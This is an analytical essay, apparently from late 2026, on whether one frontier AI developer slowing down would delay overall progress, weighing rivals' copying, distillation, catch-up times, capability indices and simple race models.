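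Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) noted that they nevertheless proposed different remedies. Coxon raised the possibility of a ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. The blogger concluded that the two disagree about who should be in control but hardly at all about the danger.

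In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how wanting to lead affects a company. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left partly because of doubts that the company's existence made the world better off. In Zarkesh's account, people who believe that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make the company fall behind. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

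This objection becomes stronger as the number of rivals grows. With more companies close behind, one of them is nearly always about to overtake, so the leader is tempted to compromise more often. The lead it would protect by compromising is also worth less, since it is perhaps only a few weeks. A company could reasonably cut some corners to preserve a two-year lead over a reckless rival, but this is much harder to justify for a month's lead over the nearest of seven.

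### How one company can influence all the others

The best reply to these arguments is that influence need not divide equally. If eight companies divide the industry's researchers among themselves, each has an eighth of them on average. But all eight can adopt the same safeguard, and the company that invented it loses nothing when the others copy it.

Amodei relies on several ways for Anthropic to influence the industry besides recruitment. Other companies can use safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Customers sometimes favour responsible practices, which gives competitors another reason to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry. None of these effects obviously weakens as rivals are added, and a published technique does more good if seven companies use it than if one does. It can also reach the careless developers that a careful company's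 lead does not affect. CA23 criticises Anthropic's strategy but acknowledges that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

Influence through government could go further, because a law also binds companies that would never copy a competitor voluntarily. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so alone. By November, according to his second essay, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps for the whole industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the heads of two rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, also responded favourably to the wider plan. This sequence fits the idea that one company can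 set the agenda for many, but does not prove it, because the attack on Hugging Face had caused widespread alarm that summer and the government might have asked for evaluators anyway.

Karpf thinks Amodei should not have this role. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei proposed the rules. This objection is strong only if one company has a lot of influence, so it counts against the idea that leadership no longer matters. But it also means that such influence is not always good for safety. When a draft AI bill written by Anthropic leaked, Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

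Safety frameworks offer a longer record. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and by October 2025 twelve other organisations had published their own. The practice spread as the industry grew. Governments helped by persuading sixteen companies to promise such frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Bad features can spread too. The clauses that let a company take its competitors' behaviour into account may be an example, since Anthropic's framework had one from the start.

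Evidence that influence does not shrink as the number of rivals grows would have to include the share of rivals that adopt a practice, not just the count. If two companies copy each new safeguard whether there are three rivals or seven, the share falls from two thirds to less than a third. It also matters which companies copy, because if most of the risk comes from one of the seven, adoption by the other six does little to reduce it.

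Researchers could also test Amodei's belief that a company has more influence when it is in front. Since the lead has changed hands several times, they could compare how quickly rivals copied Anthropic's practices when it was ahead and when it was behind. If the difference were small, Anthropic could slow down and keep most of its influence.

The most telling practices would be those that require a real sacrifice, because a company can publish a framework without giving up much. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in capability research is a good candidate, since it slows the company and no law required it. If most of Anthropic's rivals introduced the same wait before any government required it, that would be strong evidence that one company can still influence a crowded industry.

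## The case that the leaders pull the others forward

The number of companies can overstate the number of separate efforts. Suppose three of eight developers find new methods and the other five reproduce them a few months later. If one of the three slows down, only the other two can take its place at the frontier, because the five copiers depend on methods that someone else has already found. The effect of slowing one leader on the industry's pace is therefore closer to what it would be with three companies than with eight.

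Slowing one leader holds back the copiers only if that company would have supplied something the other leaders would not. If most of what the copiers learn comes from the slowed company, they fall behind along with it. But if all three leaders make much the same discoveries at about the same time, the copiers can learn from the other two and lose very little.

### How progress spreads

The most open channel is publication. When a developer describes a method or releases its code, others can use it without repeating the failed experiments. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, describes how Meta set out to replicate GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020. Two years later, Meta published an equally good model, OPT-175B. The final training run cost Meta about $1.7 million in compute, compared with about $12 million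 for OpenAI, and the core team had 11 people instead of 25. Published knowledge explains only part of the saving, because much of it came from newer chips that were up to six times as efficient.

Rethink Priorities expected the top developers to publish less in future. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a 2026 paper on how smaller developers catch up, acknowledges that frontier companies may keep some of their advances from spreading. The more advances they keep to themselves, the slower their followers progress, and the less a follower loses when a leader slows down.

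Knowing that a method works also helps a rival, because it can commit staff and chips to the method with much less fear of wasting them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, but several other developers had reasoning models within months, and some of them used several times less compute. A leader that slows down delays its next demonstration of this kind, but rivals can still use what they learned from earlier ones.

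People who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. Several of Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they did not have to learn how from a paper. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) links faster product updates and patents to hiring AI staff from firms that experiment a lot and have few layers of management. However, trademarks and patents are a crude measure of frontier research, and firms that were already growing quickly may simply hire more of these people. Slowing a company could temporarily increase this flow of knowledge if researchers who want to keep training models leave for a rival.

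One company's success also attracts money to others. Rethink Priorities found that publicity about GPT-3 did the most to speed up the development of similar models, followed by donated computing power. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 on chips that the cloud company CoreWeave let it use for free. CoreWeave wanted to test its hardware and learn what training a language model required. EleutherAI produced only a much smaller model, but commercial investors have far more to spend. Once a rival has bought its chips, it will use them whether or not the leader slows down.

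A successful copier may also slow the leaders it copies from by drawing money away from them. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it offered performance near the frontier for 40% less. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), this put pressure on American companies' prices and made it harder to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

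The most disputed channel is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them. The developer throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest. It then usually trains that model further with reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. If Anthropic had released that model later, MiniMax would have had to keep learning from the older one or turn to another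 company's.

A release hold would have had the same effect on MiniMax as a slowdown, because distillation requires access to the model. A leader can therefore hold back its distillers without slowing its own research. Conversely, if a company slows its research but releases a finished model on time, its distillers lose nothing until the next model is late.

### How quickly open models catch up

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of copying by comparing closed models, which only their developers can run, with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. They divided the history of language models into three eras and chose benchmarks that mattered in each, because old tests become too easy to distinguish new models. They scaled the scores so that the era's best result was 100, then averaged them,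 counting each benchmark equally. Finally, they measured how long an open model took to match the era's first leading closed model.

The time it took to catch up with a leading model roughly halved with each era. In the first, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI released it. The second era began with o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched it 8.5 months later, in May 2025. The third is the era of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Two Chinese models caught up in this era. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, after six months.

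Cloutier and colleagues describe the same cycle in each era. A frontier company makes an advance, puts it into a product and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did and reproduce it. This fits the view that leaders pull followers along. But OpenAI opened the first two eras and Anthropic the third, so slowing OpenAI in 2025 might not have delayed useful agents much.

The trend covers only three eras, and the choice of models and benchmarks was partly subjective. Developers can also train specifically for public benchmarks. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis composite, but SemiAnalysis staff prefer Fable for their daily work. The catch-up times are also measured from release to release. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, so a follower that seems a few months behind may be considerably further behind a leader's unreleased models.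 A follower that matches the first model of an era may also still be behind the frontier, because OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the third era.

Catch-up times could have shortened without developers getting better at copying. If everyone's research became twice as fast, a follower would close the same gap in half the time even if it copied nothing. The followers also started the second era closer, with the best open model 12.1 points behind, compared with 35.8 at the start of the first era. The catch-up times are better evidence of how soon rivals can reach a known level than of how they would do with nobody ahead of them.

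### Whether others would have scaled without OpenAI

OpenAI's early years offer one way to think about what would happen without a leader. Before GPT-3, few researchers were sure that language models would keep improving if developers made them much larger and trained them on more text. OpenAI bet heavily that they would. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, a critic of the "someone else will do it anyway" argument suggested that without this bet, it might have been years, perhaps decades, before anyone tried. Many academics at the time doubted the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, and neural networks had once been out of fashion for a long time. Others think that several groups were close and that OpenAI brought the breakthrough forward by months.

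Rethink Priorities found evidence that the leaders do influence other developers. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but they seem to have lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. If that is right, the number of companies able to build GPT-3 in 2019 would have been a poor predictor of how many were about to build a model like it.

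On the other side, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. That timing doesn't show what DeepMind would have done without the paper. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, has given a more useful account. He has said that the people behind Gopher began scaling up language models soon after his move, and that GPT-3 then gave the organisation a push. So the work started before OpenAI published GPT-3, though perhaps with some help from Irving, who had just left OpenAI.

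Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another group would have reached the same results in about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This is a judgement based on a few cases, and it concerns only the papers. If OpenAI had never bet on scaling, there would also have been no GPT-2, no rumours and no departing staff, and the delay could well have been longer. Given DeepMind's early start, though, a delay of a year or two seems more plausible than one of decades.

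Such an effect would probably be smaller today, since every large developer now knows that scaling works and investors have paid for the chips. In the same 2023 debate, a defender of the "anyway" argument thought the field would be set back only a year or two if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all disappeared. Slowing one company could still matter a great deal if that company was about to prove an idea its rivals did not believe in, though outsiders probably would not know this beforehand.

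### How far Chinese developers depend on American models

The essay *America First*, from August 2026, reverses Bessent's argument about China by suggesting that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. The essay concedes that this is speculation and calls for a measure of how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. Its argument concerns slowing all American developers, since a Chinese company can distil from another American developer's models if only one slows.

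Chinese companies almost certainly distil American models on a large scale. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing so. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless and distillation a common practice. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use.

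In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. They warned that relying too much on this method could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

How much distillation contributes is much less clear. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. The number of exchanges does not resolve this disagreement. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the campaigns Anthropic described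 in February, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. It doubts that this makes up for having roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, as many Chinese developers did in early 2026.

Distillation also has technical limits. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that training on another model's answers helps mainly at the start of fine-tuning, for example when a model is first trained in a new field. Developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, where a model learns much better from its own attempts than from another model's answers. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Lambert therefore expects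 distillation to become less important.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that Chinese developers distil mostly because it is cheaper than paying human experts to write examples. DeepSeek once trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without any such examples. This worked, though the process was less efficient and the model was a little odd. The blog Interconnected similarly predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories that lack the data of a large technology company.

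Kimi K3 is a partial test. It reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos months ahead of schedule, according to Fortune (2026), although export controls had restricted both Mythos and Fable for a time. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for K3 to have learned from it. The head of Arena, a company that ranks models, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But K3 may have learned from older American models, and Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls it "somewhat distilled". K3 is therefore good evidence that a Chinese developer does not need to learn from the newest American model, but much weaker evidence that it does not need to learn from any American model.

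*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, acknowledges that benchmarks cannot distinguish between abilities a developer copied from other models and abilities it built itself. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, proposes a way to measure how far one model derives from others. Such a measure could detect copying, but it would not show how well the copier would have done without it.

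Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test. EconoTimes reports that they left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to the company's early results in October. If Chinese developers depend heavily on Claude, their next models should arrive later than the earlier trend suggests. On-time releases would be harder to interpret, because the developers could have switched to other American models or to strong open ones.

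Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, and a shortage of chips and money could also explain the gap. Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, Fortune reported, and the US restricts sales of advanced chips to China. If the supply of chips limits Chinese progress, an American slowdown changes little there, because it does not take any chips away from Chinese companies. Distillation complicates this because it lets a developer get by with fewer chips, but a company can lag without copying the leaders.

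Chinese developers also do original research that others use. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a method for reinforcement learning, and MLA, a more efficient way for a model to handle long texts. American companies build on Chinese models too (Hsiao 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). The American company Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The more of this work Chinese developers do, the less an American slowdown holds them back, and the stronger the case for counting them as separate efforts.

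### Catching up with a paused leader

Even a follower that depends heavily on copying will catch up with a leader that stops, because the leader's existing models and methods are still there to learn from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with two countries. The follower's progress each month is the sum of its own research and a fixed fraction of the gap between it and the leader:

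follower's speed = *a* + *δ* × gap,

where *a* is the speed of its own research and *δ* (delta) is the fraction of the gap it closes each month by copying. While the gap is wide, most of the progress can come from copying. When the leader stops, the gap narrows, there is less left to copy and the follower slows down. But its own research still carries it past the leader eventually. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to draw level.

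From then on, the follower has only its own research, which in the same example advances at about 13% of the leader's full-effort speed from the same level. Dependence on the leader therefore does little to keep a follower from capabilities that already exist, but much more to keep it from those nobody has reached yet. A leader that slows without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research.

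Gan finds that copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. This figure follows from the assumption that catching up takes 12 months, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project, so it is not evidence of how much real companies copy.

The model also has only one leader. If one of several leaders pauses, the others keep moving, and a follower can still copy them. The follower then does not have to slow to the speed of its own research, even if it depends completely on other companies' ideas.

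## How many developers are close to the frontier

On 1 September 2026, two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were within three months of the frontier of released models. Five were within six months, and eight were within seven. The same data could therefore be used to say that a slowed company has one serious rival or seven, depending on the cutoff. The counts would also change with a different index or month.

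### From a score to a number of months

Those counts use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch estimates the ability a model needs to score 50% and how steeply scores rise with ability. It then finds the ability score for each model that best predicts its results. A plain average would be misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

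Epoch converts a gap in points into a gap in time by finding the last date on which the world's best model was no better than the follower's model. The follower's lag is the time since that date.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has an ECI of 157.3. In February 2026 the best released model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had an ECI of 156.2. The frontier passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6. On 1 September, Moonshot was therefore 180 days, or 5.9 months, behind.

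This is the strict version of the method, and Epoch prefers a more lenient one because the scores are uncertain. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates every score each time, and counts a follower as level with an older frontier model if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Kimi K3 would probably pass this test against GPT-5.4 Pro, which would cut Kimi K3's lag to 4.3 months.

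Epoch AI calculated that from January to May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones by the lenient rule and six months behind by the strict one. The average gap was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is almost seven months.

All these figures measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. Replacement depends instead on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two times are equal only if the follower closes that gap as fast as the frontier originally crossed it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI in July, but expected Moonshot to need about 8.6 months to match the best American model announced by then. The longer figure is less certain because it is a forecast from a trend line.

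### The count in late 2026

Several developers have released better models since September. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured two of them on the Progress Index, the testing company Artificial Analysis's scale for tracking models over time. Raschka used essentially Epoch's strict method, which finds the day a closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

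For most other developers, the evidence from late 2026 shows their order but provides no dates. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its Intelligence Index, which compares current models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, so Google was probably no further behind than Moonshot. The best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai whose weights were already public scored 32. Ergo scores about 38 on the same index (Lambert, 2026, *Podcast #21*), so DeepSeek and Z.ai are probably more than six months behind.

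The table combines these figures. The September column applies the strict rule to Epoch's scores. The last column is an estimate, least certain for xAI, Meta and Alibaba.

| Developer | Months behind on 1 September (ECI) | Newer evidence | Estimate for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | First on the Progress Index, 3 December | At the frontier |
| OpenAI | 2.8 | Second on the Intelligence Index, November | Within 3 months |
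| Google | 5.9 | Ahead of Moonshot on the Intelligence Index, October | Within about 3 months |
| Moonshot | 5.9 | 93 days behind, 3 December | About 3 months |
| Amazon | No recent model | 177 days behind, 3 December | About 6 months |
| xAI | 6.8 | Newer model, Grok 4.7 | About 6 months |
| Meta | 6.8 | Newer model, Muse Wonder | About 6 months |
| Alibaba | 5.9 | None | 6 to 12 months |
| DeepSeek | 6.8 | Behind Amazon on the Intelligence Index | 6 to 12 months |
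| Z.ai | 9.4 | Behind Amazon on the Intelligence Index | 6 to 12 months |

By these estimates, four developers are within about three months of the frontier, seven are within about six months, and all ten are within a year. Alibaba is in the last group because its best model in September, Qwen 3.8 Max, would be nine months behind by December if nothing had replaced it.

How far behind a developer can be and still count as close to the frontier depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If a leader pauses for six weeks, a rival six months behind cannot take its place before it resumes. For Anthropic's delay from November to January, the relevant rivals are therefore OpenAI and perhaps Google. Citing eight or ten competitors to argue that a short pause is pointless means counting companies that could not respond in time. If Anthropic stopped for a year, any of the other nine developers might overtake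 it.

### How quickly positions change

A developer's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, when the lag drops at once. On 8 June 2026, Anthropic was just over three months behind OpenAI on the ECI. The next day it released Claude Fable 5 and moved into first place.

Over a longer period the swings are larger. One calculation compares each developer's best ECI score, from 2024 to February 2026, with a straight line through the scores of the frontier models. OpenAI ranged from 1.6 months ahead of the line to 5.7 months behind it, and Google from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 behind. Anthropic's lag ranged from 1.2 to 7.1 months, Alibaba's from 3.3 to 10, xAI's from 1 to 11.5, DeepSeek's from 1.8 to 11.9, Meta's from 5 to 19.5, and the French company Mistral's from 4.6 to 17.8. All eight developers were within five months of the line at some point and more than five and a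 half months behind it at another. A count on any one day therefore leaves out companies that are behind only because they are between releases.

The number of developers close to the frontier can change suddenly. In early April 2026, Meta's best model was a year old and about 19 months behind the frontier. Meta then released Muse Spark, which was less than five months behind. Anyone deciding in March whether to slow down would have had good reason to leave Meta out of the count, but that count would have been wrong within weeks.

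Amazon's return was even harder to foresee. Its best model in Epoch's September table dates from December 2024 and scores below the original GPT-4. In July 2026 the company closed its AGI laboratory, and Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, said everyone then assumed its line of models was dead. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. A company with enough money and chips can evidently come back within months, so the developers that could be close to the frontier next year outnumber those that are close today.

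The number can also rise because several companies release models at about the same time. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index then in use. Six weeks later Moonshot, xAI, Z.ai and Meta had one too, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). A count of companies above a fixed score can mislead, because more companies pass that score as the frontier advances. But in this case the field did get closer. Claude Fable 5 stayed first with 60 points while its lead shrank from four points to one. Google was not among the six, though by October it was one of the leading three or four.

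Leads have also become short. GPT-4 was at the top of the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay of any model, at a little over three months. A company can stay in first place for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI led the ECI for six months, from December 2025 to June 2026, with four successive models, but Anthropic was only about three months behind at the end of that period.

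### Why the measures disagree

In July 2026, scaling01 found Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind the American frontier on the Intelligence Index, but around five months behind on the ECI. At the time, the Intelligence Index gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 handles well, and did not adjust for benchmark difficulty. scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor guide to general ability.

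Three months later, a change to the Intelligence Index widened Moonshot's measured gap. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, it scored 55 and ranked second, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later Artificial Analysis switched to a new version of the index, and the same model was 12 points behind.

One likely reason for the wider gap is that 60% of the new index comes from tests with secret questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train for. But the new index also gives a quarter of its weight to science, where Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak, although it beat every other model on one of the index's coding tests. On a test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. So some of the wider gap is a real difference in ability that the old index missed.

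A comparison of 17 benchmarks from 2026 measured how many months open models took to match each score a closed model had reached. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The true lag on the private benchmarks may be smaller. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from the developer, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Closed developers had also had some access to the questions for some private benchmarks.

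Moonshot's and Amazon's recent models are open, or were due to be. If the table understates their lags by as much as this comparison suggests, Moonshot would no longer be within three months of the frontier, and Amazon would no longer be within six.

The gap also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag for open models of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, measured in October 2026 with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model, and about 7 months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The order of the leading models also changes with the ability tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI, by 166 points to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167.

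Three Anthropic models scored highest on *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's test of tax work, and the best passed 10.8% of attempts. Models from Meta and xAI came next, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's, while Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max passed none. These scores are too low to show how far behind a model is, but they suggest that some developers close to the frontier on general indexes are not close in every kind of paid work.

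The measure of how close developers are to the frontier should match the purpose of the slowdown. If the aim is to delay AI that can carry out AI research, performance on software engineering and research tasks matters most. If the aim is to give software companies time to repair security flaws, the relevant number is how many developers are close to the frontier in cybersecurity, regardless of their scores in mathematics.

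Unreleased models are the largest unknown. Epoch can score a model only if enough public benchmark results exist, so its frontier includes only released models. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 estimates its ECI at about 161, a level no released model reached until 23 April. Counting leaders' unreleased models would lengthen the lags in the table, but followers have unreleased models too. Between February and September, Google released several of its smaller Flash models but no larger model that scored higher, so its lag of 5.9 months in September may partly reflect what it chose to release.

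### When developers are unequal in size

A company with a twentieth of the industry's computing power is less likely to take over from a leader than one with a third of it, yet a simple count treats them alike. Economists have the same problem when they measure how concentrated a market is. They square each company's share, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²),

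where each *s* is one company's share. The result is the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated.

Suppose five developers have 30%, 30%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the compute. The squares of these shares add up to 0.255, and one divided by 0.255 is about 3.9, so the five are equivalent to about 3.9 equal-sized developers. If one of the two largest stops, the remaining four are equivalent to 3.0.

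The difference between the number of companies and the effective number is greater when many of the companies are small. If there were three equally large leaders and five developers with a tenth as much compute each, there would be eight companies but an effective number of only 4.0. The five small developers together would raise the effective number as much as one more leader would. Many Chinese developers were about this small relative to the leaders in early 2026.

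Revenue, which pays for much of the compute, gives a similar picture. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic earn equal amounts and the six Chinese companies divide theirs equally, these eight companies have an effective number of 2.4. A less equal division would lower that number. Revenue probably exaggerates the imbalance, since a company like Alibaba can pay for AI research out of its other businesses.

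The shares also change quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, so Anthropic's is rising by about a third a year relative to OpenAI's. If the largest companies keep growing faster than the rest, the effective number could fall even as new developers enter.

Compute is an imperfect guide to which developers can replace one another. Moonshot is much closer to the frontier than its size would suggest, partly because copying is cheaper than discovery. A small company may be able to match a level others have already reached but be unable to pay for the first training run at the next one. The effective number is therefore most useful for estimating how many developers could advance the frontier if a leader stopped, and the plain count for estimating how many could soon match what a leader already has.

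### Removing one developer from the record

Another way to measure how much one developer matters is to delete all its models from Epoch's table and see when the remaining developers reached each capability level. This leave-one-out measure doesn't require a limit in months or an estimate of size. The following table applies it to OpenAI.

| ECI level | First model to reach it | First model from another developer | Delay |
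|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 103 days |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 126 days |
| 158 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 96 days |
| 161 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 47 days |

Without OpenAI's models, the released frontier would have reached these levels between seven weeks and four months later. The delay at any one level can change a lot with a small change in one model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, has an ECI of 154.98. If it had scored 0.02 points higher, the delay at 155 would have been 56 days instead of 126, and the uncertainty in its score is far larger than 0.02 points.

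The same exercise gives a very different result for Anthropic. Between September 2024 and the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every model that set a new record on the ECI came from OpenAI or Google, so deleting Anthropic's models would not have delayed any of those records. It would have mattered only from June onwards, because no other developer in Epoch's table had reached Fable 5's score by 1 September, 84 days after its release. But Anthropic was close behind for much of the earlier period, and it had Mythos Preview in February, so the record of released models understates its part in the race.

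Anthropic's models also matter more once OpenAI's are removed. Without OpenAI's models, Anthropic is the first to reach 155, 126 days after GPT-5.2 Pro. If Anthropic's models are removed too, the delay grows to 217 days, ending with Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in February, at 154.6. Having many developers six months behind would not have made up for the loss of one leader any faster than the runner-up did, but it limits the delay if several leaders stop together.

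These delays show how the record would change if a developer's models vanished and nothing else changed. This understates the delay for OpenAI, because rivals keep what they learned from its models, such as how to build reasoning models.

Other omissions could have the opposite effect. Without OpenAI, its researchers would have worked for other companies, and those companies could have rented its chips and sold to its customers. Companies also time their releases partly in response to competitors. Without GPT-5.2 Pro, Anthropic might have hurried to be the first to pass 155, or felt free to spend another month on testing.

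## How far one slowdown delays the frontier if rivals do not react

Removing OpenAI's models from the record delays the frontier by between seven weeks and four months, but nobody can repeat that exercise for an industry with two developers or twelve. The three simple models below make it possible to compare industries with different numbers of developers. They assume that rivals hire, buy chips and train as they would have done without the slowdown. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe real companies.

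### Independent search

Economists model patent races as several firms looking for the same invention. In Loury's (1979) *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm has a constant chance of finding it in any period, and the first to succeed wins the whole prize. A firm's chance depends on how much it spends, but not on how long it has been looking or what other firms have learned.

Suppose each of *N* AI developers has a chance *h* of reaching some milestone in any month. The chances add up, so the expected wait until somebody reaches it is 1/(*Nh*) months. If one developer stops for good, the expected wait rises to 1/((*N* − 1)*h*). The difference is the pace effect:

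added wait = 1 / (*h* × *N* × (*N* − 1)).

If *h* is 1/60, the expected wait is 15 months with four developers and 20 with three, so stopping one of four adds five months on average. Three times out of four, another developer would have been first anyway, and stopping this one causes no delay. In the remaining quarter of cases, the delay averages 20 months, because the other three developers' earlier failures have brought them no closer to success.

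The analysis so far assumes that each developer brings its own compute and talent. If developers instead divide a fixed pool of both, the expected wait is the same however many there are. If that wait is 20 months, stopping one of *N* developers adds 20/(*N* − 1) months.

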